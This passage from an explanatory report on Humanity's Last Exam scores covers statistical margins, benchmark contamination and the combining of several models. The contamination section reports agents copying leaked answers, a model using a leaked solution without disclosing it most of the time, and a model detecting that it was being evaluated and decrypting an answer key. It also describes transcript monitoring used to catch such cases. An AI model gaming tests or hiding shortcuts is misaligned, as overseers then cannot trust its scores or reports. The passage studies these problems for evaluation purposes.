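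$$\frac{1.96}{2{,}500}\sqrt{300 + 225 - \frac{(300-225)^2}{2{,}500}} \approx 0.018$$

The gap is 3.0 ± 1.8 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 525 questions would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 300 to 225 would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

The paired margin is smaller because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the exam contained too many difficult questions, both scores would fall and the difference between them would change little. Pairing reduces the margin less when the models get different questions right. If A alone answered 500 questions correctly and B alone answered 425, the gap would still be 3.0 points, but the margin would grow to 2.4.

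The same method could separate some of the models that tie for second place. The third and sixth entries on the leaderboard scored 46.44% and 44.32%, a gap of 53 questions. If one was right and the other wrong on 525 questions, the margin of error would be 1.8 points and the 2.1-point gap would probably be real. Scale Labs could check this with replies it has already marked.

A strict rule can be useful on a long leaderboard because it reduces false alarms. A leaderboard with 55 entries has 1,485 possible pairs. If all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 74 false differences. The non-overlap rule would produce about eight, or fewer after allowing for the shared questions. But a buyer choosing between two particular models is making only one comparison, and should use the paired margin.

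None of these margins accounts for errors in the answer key, a lenient judge or a different set of tools. They also don't measure calibration. The second and third entries on the leaderboard differ in accuracy by only 0.06 points, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%, so the second entry's stated confidence is a much better guide to whether it is right.

### What a score report should state

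To compare HLE scores, readers need a description of each run as well as the number. The Fable 5.1 result without tools, for example, could read: "60.9%, Claude Fable 5.1, original HLE, all 2,500 questions, no tools, maximum effort, limit of 1 million tokens, average of five attempts, marked by Claude Opus 4.6, run by Anthropic, September 2026." If the run uses tools, the report should list them and any blocked websites. It should also give the prompt, the margin of error and the number of refused questions, and explain whether those questions counted as wrong or went to another model.

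Anthropic publishes most of this, though its summary table has no margins of error. The most useful addition would be the model's mark for every question on every attempt. Other researchers could then remove image questions or questions with faulty answer keys, or calculate a paired margin of error for a comparison with another model, without paying to run the exam again.

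## Contamination: evidence that models have seen or looked up the answers

HLE's public questions and answers have been online since early 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so that model's training text could include more than a year of copies and discussions of the exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately in its results table, because their makers had access to the questions. All the current record holders were released after the exam. But access doesn't guarantee a high score. Claude 4 Sonnet, which is in the separate group, scored 7.8%, no better than the older o1.

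Contamination can happen when the training text includes the test questions, when a developer trains a model on close imitations of them, or when a model with web access finds the answers during the test.

### Test questions in the training text

Developers train models on text from much of the web, which includes copies of public tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test questions also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions, and that some developers add test questions to the training data to raise their models' scores.

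The simplest check is an overlap search, in which software scans the training text for long runs of words from the test and removes the documents that match. It misses paraphrases and translations, and it can also flag text unrelated to the exam. For example, HLE's linguistics sample question quotes a verse of the Psalms that appears on many websites. Since developers rarely publish their training text, outsiders usually can't run the search.

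Some test makers put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on one of the files. Both uses work reliably only if every copy keeps the string. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of HLE and GPQA from which other people had removed it. A model's failure to recite the string is therefore weak evidence that it never saw the questions.

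Testers can also reword a question or change its numbers, so that a memorised answer no longer fits. A large drop in accuracy suggests memorisation, if the new version is no harder. Changing the numbers is practical for many mathematics problems, but not for the question about the hummingbird's tail bone, which has none. A model trained on several paraphrases of a question may also answer a new one correctly.

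Developers say little about removing HLE in particular from training data. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but that some leakage is inevitable. For images, Anthropic compares short digital fingerprints that can match even after small changes to a picture. In the September card, the section on training data mentions only general cleaning methods, such as removing duplicates. The section on HLE describes precautions only for the run with tools. It mentions no check for memorised answers in the run without tools, which scored 60.9%.

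Anthropic is more open about ArXivMath, a test built from the summaries of recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on problems from June 2026, the last month its training data covers. The company says it has not checked for overlap and cannot rule out some contamination.

For SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic has a Claude model compare each solution with the reference solution and score it for memorisation. This comparison works best on long answers. Many HLE answers are a single number or word, which a model could reach by reasoning, recall or luck. Comparing the model's explanation with the question writer's rationale would be more informative, since two people who solve a problem independently rarely explain it in the same words.

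### Practice on imitations

A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble a test's without copying them. For example, a developer might pay anatomists to write a thousand short-answer questions about obscure bones and tendons in birds. The model would learn some real anatomy, but also what HLE's writers tend to ask and how precise an answer they expect. A search for overlapping text would find nothing, because the practice questions share no wording with the exam.

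Private questions by the same writers would not expose this kind of training either, because it would help about equally on both sets. A better check is a test of the same subject, written by different people in a different format. If a model does far better on the exam than on the other test, and other models do not, this kind of training is a plausible explanation.

Whether training on similar exam questions counts as contamination depends partly on how the term is defined. Students practise on past papers, and people still accept their results. A score raised by such training still accurately measures how well the model answers that kind of question, but it is a poorer guide to the model's wider expertise, because the training covered the exam and not the rest of the field.

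### Answers found online during the test

Answers found during a test are easier to study, because a search leaves a record. Han and colleagues at Scale AI ran HLE on three of Perplexity's search agents in May and June 2025 and logged every web page the agents retrieved. They looked for copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Access to the official copy there is restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies.

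Each agent retrieved suspected copies of 80 to 86 questions, or about 3.4% of those it completed. In one case, an agent compared its answer with the one in the copy and submitted the copied answer. One agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on these questions than on the others, and another's was 20 points higher.

The affected questions might simply have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. The effect on the whole exam is roughly

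$$0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

That is only about a quarter of the margin of error on a leading HLE score, but it could still affect which of two closely matched systems ranks first.

The detection method flagged any address that contained both "huggingface" and "hle", so it would have counted unrelated datasets with words like "athletes" in their addresses. It also missed copies on all other sites. To look for other sources, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages dated before the exam's release. HLE scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above scores without search. Newer pages were therefore helping, although some may have contained legitimate research rather than leaked answers. The date filter was also unreliable for pages with missing dates.

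Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3.4% figure does not apply to every search agent. The researchers suspected that these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the protection would disappear as the tools improved.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of retrieved pages. They used URL patterns to find suspicious search results and measured the longest passage that each page shared with the question. They then used a judge model to decide whether the page gave the answer. On a set of medical questions that people also checked, the judge model found 83% of the leaks with no false positives.

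Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent was tested on 149 biomedical questions from HLE. The table groups these questions by the most serious leak the agent encountered.

| What the agent encountered | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 77 | 20.8 |
| A suspicious address only | 66 | 27.3 |
| The question's text or source, without the answer | 3 | 0 |
| The question and its answer | 3 | 100 |

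Suspicious web addresses came up for almost half of the 149 questions, but the agent found the answer to only three (2%), so an address alone is poor evidence of a leak. Given the small sample, the 2% rate is compatible with Scale AI's 3.4%.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised the HLE score by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy of 24.8% and the 20.8% in the first row. It is probably too high, because even if the agent would have missed all three leaked questions without help, the leaks added only two points. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious address but no answer. Those questions may have been easier, or the gap may be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference between the first two rows is about 14 points.

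Search agents find the answers to older tests far more often. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites reproduce. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can have added very little. The same leak rate could inflate HLE scores much more, because models still miss many of its questions.

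### How developers block and review searches

For its HLE runs with tools, Anthropic blocks more than 70 websites and individual pages. Nine are Hugging Face or mirrors of it. Others are homework-help sites, the exam's own website, the *Nature* article and two posts on X. The list also covers web archives and a translation service, which could display a blocked page under another address. The list is a good indication of how widely the questions have spread, but it can include only pages that somebody has already found.

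As a second precaution, Claude Opus 5 reads every transcript and flags cases where the tested model seems to have taken an answer from a source about HLE. Anthropic marks the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. This may slightly lower the score, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without help. Anthropic doesn't say in its section on HLE how many cases it found for Fable 5.1.

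Reviewers need the full transcript because a model may use a leaked answer without mentioning it in its final response. Anthropic tested this with programming tasks whose files contained a leaked solution. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small and the tasks were unlike exam questions, but the result is a good reason not to rely on models to report their own shortcuts.

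Longer searches give a model more chances to find a leak. An unsigned online note, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, describes the model's behaviour on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In two cases the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer file. Unintended solutions were rare for both single agents and teams of agents, but teams reached them several times as often, which the note attributes to their using more tokens.

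### What HLE's private questions could detect

Comparing a model's scores on private and public questions can expose memorisation of the public ones. In 2024, Scale AI researchers did this with GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems in the style of an older public test, and found evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

HLE's organisers held back questions for the same purpose, but Scale Labs publishes neither scores on them nor the size of the set. For illustration, suppose that there are 500 private questions and that a model scores about 55% on both sets. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

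$$1.96\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{2{,}500}\right)} \approx 0.048$$

so only a gap of more than about 4.8 points would stand out from chance.

A model could memorise a lot of the exam without producing such a gap. Suppose it would score 50% unaided and has memorised a random tenth of the public questions, or 250. It would have answered half of those correctly anyway, so memorisation adds 125 correct answers and raises its public score to 55%. The expected gap is five points, and the check would detect it only about half the time. With 1,000 private questions, the threshold would fall to 3.6 points. Adding more could not lower it below about two points, because the public set has its own margin of error.

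A gap could also mean that one set is harder than the other. Scale Labs describes the private questions as "of equal quality and difficulty", but the organisers have since moved some of the harder ones into HLE-Rolling. Suppose a model scores 60% on the public questions, partly because it memorised some answers, and 55% on 500 private ones. If the organisers then remove 100 hard private questions, of which the model had answered 20 correctly, it is left with 255 correct answers out of 400, or 64%. Its private score is now higher than its public score, so comparing the two no longer reveals the memorisation.

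Testing several models of similar strength would help to separate contamination from a difference in difficulty. If five models score two points lower on the private questions than on the public ones, and a sixth scores nine points lower, difficulty probably explains the two-point drop they all share but not the sixth model's extra seven points. The organisers could publish these gaps without releasing any private questions.

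### Wrong answer keys as a test for memorisation

Errors in HLE's answer key provide another check for contamination. If a model often repeats them, that suggests it has memorised the key, because a model that works out its own answers will rarely make the same mistakes as the question writers.

If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, that is about 385 answers, and roughly 290 of them belong to questions that are not multiple choice. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the key would match 3% of those 290 by making the same mistake, which is about nine matches, give or take six. A model that had memorised a tenth of the exam would produce about 37. Counting these matches would therefore clearly reveal an amount of memorisation that testing with the private set would miss half the time.

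The check depends on a reliable list of wrong answer keys, and a model can match a wrong key without having seen it. For example, a model could have picked up the mistake about medicine ampoules from the same slide that may have misled the question's writer. The check would also miss a model that had memorised corrected answers, such as those Alibaba's researchers released in HLE-Verified.

Alibaba's results suggest a rough limit on memorisation in the models it tested. On the questions whose wording or answer key later changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the original key 7.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 matched it 14.4% of the time. If all those matches came from memory, and the models had memorised the other questions at the same rate, memory would account for at most about 8 points of DeepSeek's original score of 24.9% and 14 points of GPT-5.2's 33.4%. The real contributions were probably much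 smaller, since many of the original keys were usable and the models could have found those answers by reasoning. These models are older than the current record holders, so the limit does not apply to the newest scores.

### The move to private tests

Some testers now rely mainly on tests whose questions or answers are withheld from developers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that such tests made up 60% of its main index, the first time they had been a majority. They include the 132 programming tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 and 40 difficult physics questions from a new version of CritPt.

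Artificial Analysis has also released a public sample of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, so outsiders can inspect the questions for errors. It adjusted the sample so that accuracy is consistent with the private set. If a gap in accuracy appeared later, it would therefore be better evidence of contamination than a gap between two sets whose relative difficulty was unknown.

Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from correcting the answer key. FutureHouse could find errors in HLE only because the questions were public. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test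 the model without handing over the questions.

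## What combining models can add in theory

Some of the record scores claimed on HLE come from multi-model systems. Such a system can outscore every model in it, because different models miss different questions. But it has to submit one answer to each question without seeing the answer key, so it also needs a way to tell which model is right.

### Ways to combine models

The simplest method is a vote, in which each model answers alone and the system submits the most common answer. The software has to detect when two answers match, which is easy for multiple-choice letters and harder for formulas.

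Another method uses a verifier, a model that scores each candidate answer so that the system can submit the best one. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with an equation, where the proposed solution can be checked by substitution. Checking an answer to the hummingbird question requires knowledge of the anatomy, so a verifier without that knowledge can't identify the correct number of tendons.

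In merging, a model reads all the drafts and writes a new answer. A "mixture of agents" repeats this in layers, and the models in each layer read the drafts from the previous layer. In a debate, models criticise one another's answers and can revise their own. Routing picks one model for each question before any model answers. A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one only if the cheap model's answer seems uncertain.

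A system that uses voting, a verifier, a router or a cascade always submits an answer that one of its models gave. Merging drafts or having models debate can produce an answer that none of the drafts contained, for example by combining the method from one draft with the arithmetic from another.

### Coverage and selection

Take three models, A, B and C, that each answer 45% of an exam's questions correctly. Their errors are independent, so knowing that A missed a question says nothing about whether B missed it. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly, is

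$$1 - 0.55^3 \approx 83\%$$

Selection means choosing the final answer from the candidates without seeing the answer key. Picking a candidate at random would score 45%, and perfect selection would score 83%. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining several verifiers, also uses random selection as its baseline and perfect selection as its ceiling.

A system that submits A's answer by default can improve its score on the 38% of questions where A is wrong but B or C is right. It gains a mark only when it chooses the correct answer over A's, and it loses one whenever it replaces a correct answer from A with a wrong one. A system that chose the correct answer on 30% of those questions but discarded 10% of A's correct answers would score about 52%.

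A vote makes both kinds of change. If the right answer needs a strict majority, meaning at least two of the three models, the system scores

$$3 \times 0.45^2 \times 0.55 + 0.45^3 \approx 42.5\%$$

which is worse than any one model. B and C are both right when A is wrong on 11.1% of the questions, but both are wrong when A is right on 13.6%.

The result improves if models never give the same wrong answer, because two wrong models then can't outvote a right one. On the 41% of questions where exactly one model is right, all three answers differ. Picking one at random is right a third of the time, which adds 13.6 points and brings the score to 56%. That is still 27 points below the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

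The gap can be just as wide in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The weaker models outvoted the best one when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong.

Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method that submits one of the models' own answers can score above coverage. Such a method can therefore add at most the share of questions that the best model misses, minus the share that every model misses. The best of 67 models missed 16.4% of 330 competition mathematics problems, and 5.2% were missed by every model, which left 11.2 points to gain. Most of the routers that Chen tested on another set of questions gained nothing.

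Verifiers can also share the mistakes of the models they check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model mark free-text answers without a key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Using several verifiers doesn't automatically solve this. Lee and colleagues found that a weighting formula that assumes independent verifiers did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings.

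### Condorcet's jury theorem

The three-model vote is a small case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. When voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is independently right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that such results are central to the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

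When each model is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding models makes the majority less accurate. A strict majority of nine independent models that are each right 45% of the time would be right only 38% of the time.

With more than two options, a vote can work even if each voter is right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that the correct option is the most likely to win if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the right one 35% of the time and the most popular wrong one 20% of the time. The right option wins outright about 51% of the time with 11 voters and 97% with 101. A vote among the nine models at 45% would score about 97% if no two of them ever gave the same wrong answer.

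Both results require independence, which is a demanding condition. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it holds only if the truth itself is the last common influence on the votes. But jurors in a courtroom share the same evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Language models similarly share much of their training text. If a widely copied slide misstates the rule on medicine ampoules, a hundred models that learned from it are no more reliable than one.

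*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) identifies a deeper problem, a tension between voters' independence and their competence. Suppose half the exam is easy and half is hard, and three models are each right 85% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, with independent answers to any given question. They still average 45%, but they now mostly miss the same questions. Even if no two models ever give the same wrong answer, the vote scores only about 51%, and coverage falls to 57%. Independence is plausible here only among questions of the same difficulty, and on the hard ones the models are far from competent.

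### Multiple-choice and free-answer questions

The answer format affects voting and coverage in different ways. Multiple choice makes voting harder, because wrong models have few options to spread across. In the three-model example, let $c$ be the chance that two wrong models give the same wrong answer. The vote then scores

$$42.5\% + (1 - c) \times 13.6\%$$

With two answer options, $c$ is 1 and the score is 42.5%. With five options and random errors, $c$ is 0.25 and the score is about 53%. The vote beats a single model as long as $c$ is below 0.82. $c$ is usually lower for free-form answers, since there are many ways to get a number or a name wrong, though models that make the same mistake can still agree.

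Coverage has the opposite problem, because guessing inflates it on multiple-choice questions. Ten models that guess at random among five options would have a coverage of 89%, while a vote among them would score 20%. Chen reports that, for each of 130 GPQA Diamond questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. This is very little evidence of the models' ability, because 52 random guessers would almost certainly get the same result.

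Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five models judge the free answers. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. All the models failed the same 10 questions (12.7%), whereas at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly as multiple choice. Some of those 10 questions may be faulty. About six of the 79 would be at Epoch AI's estimated error rate for GPQA Diamond, and without options a model can rarely match a wrong answer key by luck. Guessing inflates coverage less on HLE because most of its questions are free-answer.

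### What shared errors do to the gain

To show the effect of shared errors, the table assumes that the three models give identical answers on some share of the questions and answer independently on the rest, with each model right 45% of the time on both sets. This share equals the correlation between any two models' errors, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always miss the same questions. The middle column also assumes that models never give the same wrong answer when they answer independently. All figures in the table are percentages.

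| Questions with identical answers | Strict majority | Vote with random tie-breaks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 83.4 |
| 25 | 43.1 | 53.4 | 73.8 |
| 50 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 64.2 |
| 75 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Coverage and the vote fall steadily to 45%, the score of one model. The strict-majority score rises slowly, because models that are usually wrong do better as a group when they don't outvote one another.

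Adding models can't fully make up for shared errors. In the second row, all the models fail together on at least 14% of the questions, no matter how many more are added under the same assumptions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for a standard statistical model of correlated errors, even when the system combines the answers optimally.

However, Chen proves that the correlation between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more all fail together. Three models at 45% could have no correlation between any pair and still have coverage anywhere from 74% to 94.5%. At the low end, two models are often right together but never all three, and the vote scores 65%. At the high end, either one model is right or all three are, apart from a few questions that they all miss, and the vote scores 45%, no better than one model alone.

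### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if errors were random. If $c$ were 60% in the three-model example, the vote would score about 48%, only three points above a single model. In the Colombian law test, failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the vote would score slightly below a single model.

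More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found the same among 130 models with a different measure, which compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

Two models that each answer 45% of five-option questions correctly would agree on about 28% of the questions if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 60%, $\kappa$ is about 0.45. Because $\kappa$ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, it also distinguishes a narrow preference from a confident one. When models were grouped by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers, $\kappa$ was higher in the more capable groups. Both papers tested multiple-choice questions, so neither establishes that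 the trend holds for the other formats that make up most of HLE.

Models can still share errors when their answers are free-form. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was reduced. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. Earlier research put the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

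Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For $k$ models with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member at 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

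Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another reading method it rose slightly. Two models that each miss 55% of the questions, with a correlation of $\rho$, both miss

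$$0.55^2 + \rho \times 0.55 \times 0.45$$

of them. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts this from 39% to 37%. Most of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate partner can be worth more than a more unusual one.

Different models are still more useful than repeated attempts by one. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between attempts by the same model and 0.42 between models of similar accuracy. In the table's arrangement, a vote would score 47% at a correlation of 0.80 and 51% at 0.42. A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question. In one comparison on GPQA Diamond, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases and wrong in 48% of those.

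Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure of how different models are than which company made them. They took pairs of replies to everyday prompts and compressed each pair together, since replies that share patterns take up less space. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose replies shared fewer patterns chose the same wrong answer less often, and the link was strongest on HLE. The effect on voting was modest. Per 100 questions, five-model groups picked for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups, and 0.8 more right ones.

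### Wrong answer keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, the right answer is marked incorrect, so a multi-model system faces the same noise ceiling as a single model. A vote may even do slightly worse than one model on these questions. If model A happens to share the question writer's mistake while B and C find the right answer, the vote loses the mark that A would have earned alone. Wrong keys bias coverage upward, because every extra model is another chance to match a wrong key by accident. If ten models each had an independent 3% chance of matching a wrong key, at least one would match on about a quarter of these questions.

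Wrong answer keys also make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both give the right answer are marked as sharing an error. If the three models score 45% overall and are independent on the questions with sound keys, wrong keys on 15% of the questions are enough to create a correlation of 0.14 between their marks. The distortion grows with accuracy. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong, they account for 5% of the marked errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and Goel found, since both used versions of MMLU, which has known errors in its key. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so most of the shared error there was real. HLE has a larger share of disputed answers, and its wrong keys probably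 account for more of the apparent similarity.

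## Controlled experiments on combining models

A system of several models usually makes more attempts at each question and generates more text than a single model. Either difference can raise a score by itself. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, reports that the share of programming tasks one model solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with many. To attribute a gain to combining models, an experiment has to show that the best of them could not have achieved it alone with the same resources.

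### A small manager that calls larger models

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a small model to direct larger models and tools. They started with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They rewarded correct answers more if they were cheap and fast. The trained model can take up to 50 turns on a question. On each turn, it calls a tool or another model and receives the output.

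NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* page reports that the trained manager, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on the text-only HLE questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. The manager could call GPT-5 itself, as well as GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, a Qwen coding model and two Qwen mathematics models, so its higher score does not by itself show that a very small model has more knowledge than GPT-5. Both the manager and GPT-5 could use web search, a local document search and a code interpreter, but GPT-5 could not call other models in its own run.

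The researchers also put other models in charge of the same pool. All scores are percentages on text-only HLE.

| Model in charge | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | – | 37.1 |

Qwen3-8B answers almost no questions correctly by itself, but as a manager it scored 30.6% before any special training, mainly by passing questions to GPT-5. Training it into Orchestrator added 6.5 points, so most of Orchestrator's 37.1% comes from the models it calls. Claude Opus 4.1 as manager also relied mostly on GPT-5 and came within a point of GPT-5's own score. Access to other models can lower a score too. GPT-5 as manager sent most of its calls to the weaker GPT-5-mini and lost 14 points.

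Orchestrator's lead over GPT-5 is two points, or about 43 of the 2,158 text-only questions. That is less than the 2.9-point margin of error for two separate samples of this size, though a paired comparison would be more precise. The savings in cost and time are much clearer. Orchestrator averaged 9.2 cents and 8.2 minutes per question across HLE and FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several facts, while GPT-5 with tools averaged 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes.

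In another test, the researchers replaced the pool with models that Orchestrator had not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and o3-mini but not GPT-5. Orchestrator's score fell to 22.0%, 2.2 points above Opus 4.1's score with search and code alone. In both pools, Orchestrator scored about two points more than a strong member with the same tools. Opus 4.1 may not have been the strongest member of the second pool, though, because nobody tested o3-mini with tools.

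In the experiment, GPT-5 gets the same questions and basic tools as the manager and more money per question, but it doesn't get several attempts and a way to choose among them. GPT-5 Pro's 6.8-point lead over standard GPT-5 suggests that extra computation would probably have helped. The manager's results are therefore good evidence that a mixed system can be cheaper than its best member, but much weaker evidence that it can be more capable.

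### Choosing among fifty answers

In the FUSE experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question, all from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and used several other models to help choose among them. Seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored every answer from 0 to 5 without seeing the answer key.

FUSE estimates how reliable each verifier is from the way their scores agree. Suppose three verifiers mark answers as +1 (right) or −1 (wrong), half the answers are right, and the verifiers' errors are independent. Any tendency to agree must then come from their ability to recognise right answers. If the covariances of their marks are 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.06 for 1 and 3, and 0.08 for 2 and 3, the strength of verifier 1 is

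$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.06}{0.08}} = 0.3$$

On this scale 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so verifier 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.3)/2, or 65%. The same calculation gives 70% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3, and none of these estimates needs an answer key. Real verifiers share errors, which makes the calculation inaccurate. FUSE therefore adjusts the score at which each verifier passes an answer, so that the verifiers behave as independently as possible, then calculates each one's weight.

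On 649 HLE questions, the results were:

| Way of choosing one answer from 50 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 52.1 |
| Highest average score from the seven verifiers | 51.4 |
| Best single verifier (GPT-5.2) | 53.5 |
| FUSE | 54.3 |

The researchers started with the 2,083 text-only questions in a version of HLE-Rolling and requested 100 answers to each from Gemini. They kept a question only if at least 50 requests succeeded and at least one answer was correct. Questions that Gemini never solved are useless for comparing selection methods, because every method fails on them. Removing them raises all four scores, so these are not ordinary HLE scores.

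No simple correction turns 52.1% into a normal score. If Gemini had got every removed question wrong, its accuracy on all 2,083 would have been 16%. In Alibaba's tests, it scored about 40% on the original text-only questions, so it could probably answer many of the removed ones. Some may have been removed because too many responses failed or reached the 30,000-token limit.

Since every remaining question had at least one correct answer, perfect selection would have scored close to 100%. FUSE gained 2.2 of the 48 available points, or about 14 questions. Its lead over the best single verifier was about five questions, too few to rule out chance. But the researchers needed the answer key to identify GPT-5.2 as the best verifier, and FUSE did at least as well without the key. A simple average did slightly worse than picking at random, so adding verifiers isn't enough when many of them can't judge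 the answers.

Selection worked much better on easier material. For answers by Llama 3.3 70B to GPQA Diamond, random choice scored 42.3%, FUSE 64.4% and perfect selection 75.3%, so FUSE got two-thirds of the possible gain. The researchers used up to 33 verifiers on that test, but the number of verifiers can't be the whole explanation, because FUSE also raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8% with nine verifiers on problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A plain vote among the 50 answers reached 57.7% on those problems. The main HLE results don't include such a vote, which would have needed the least compute of the alternatives to seven verifiers.

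### Mixing models or sampling the best one again

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made merging drafts popular by showing that six open models working together could beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0. In that test, a GPT-4 judge compares each reply to an everyday request with a reference reply. The score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for reply length.

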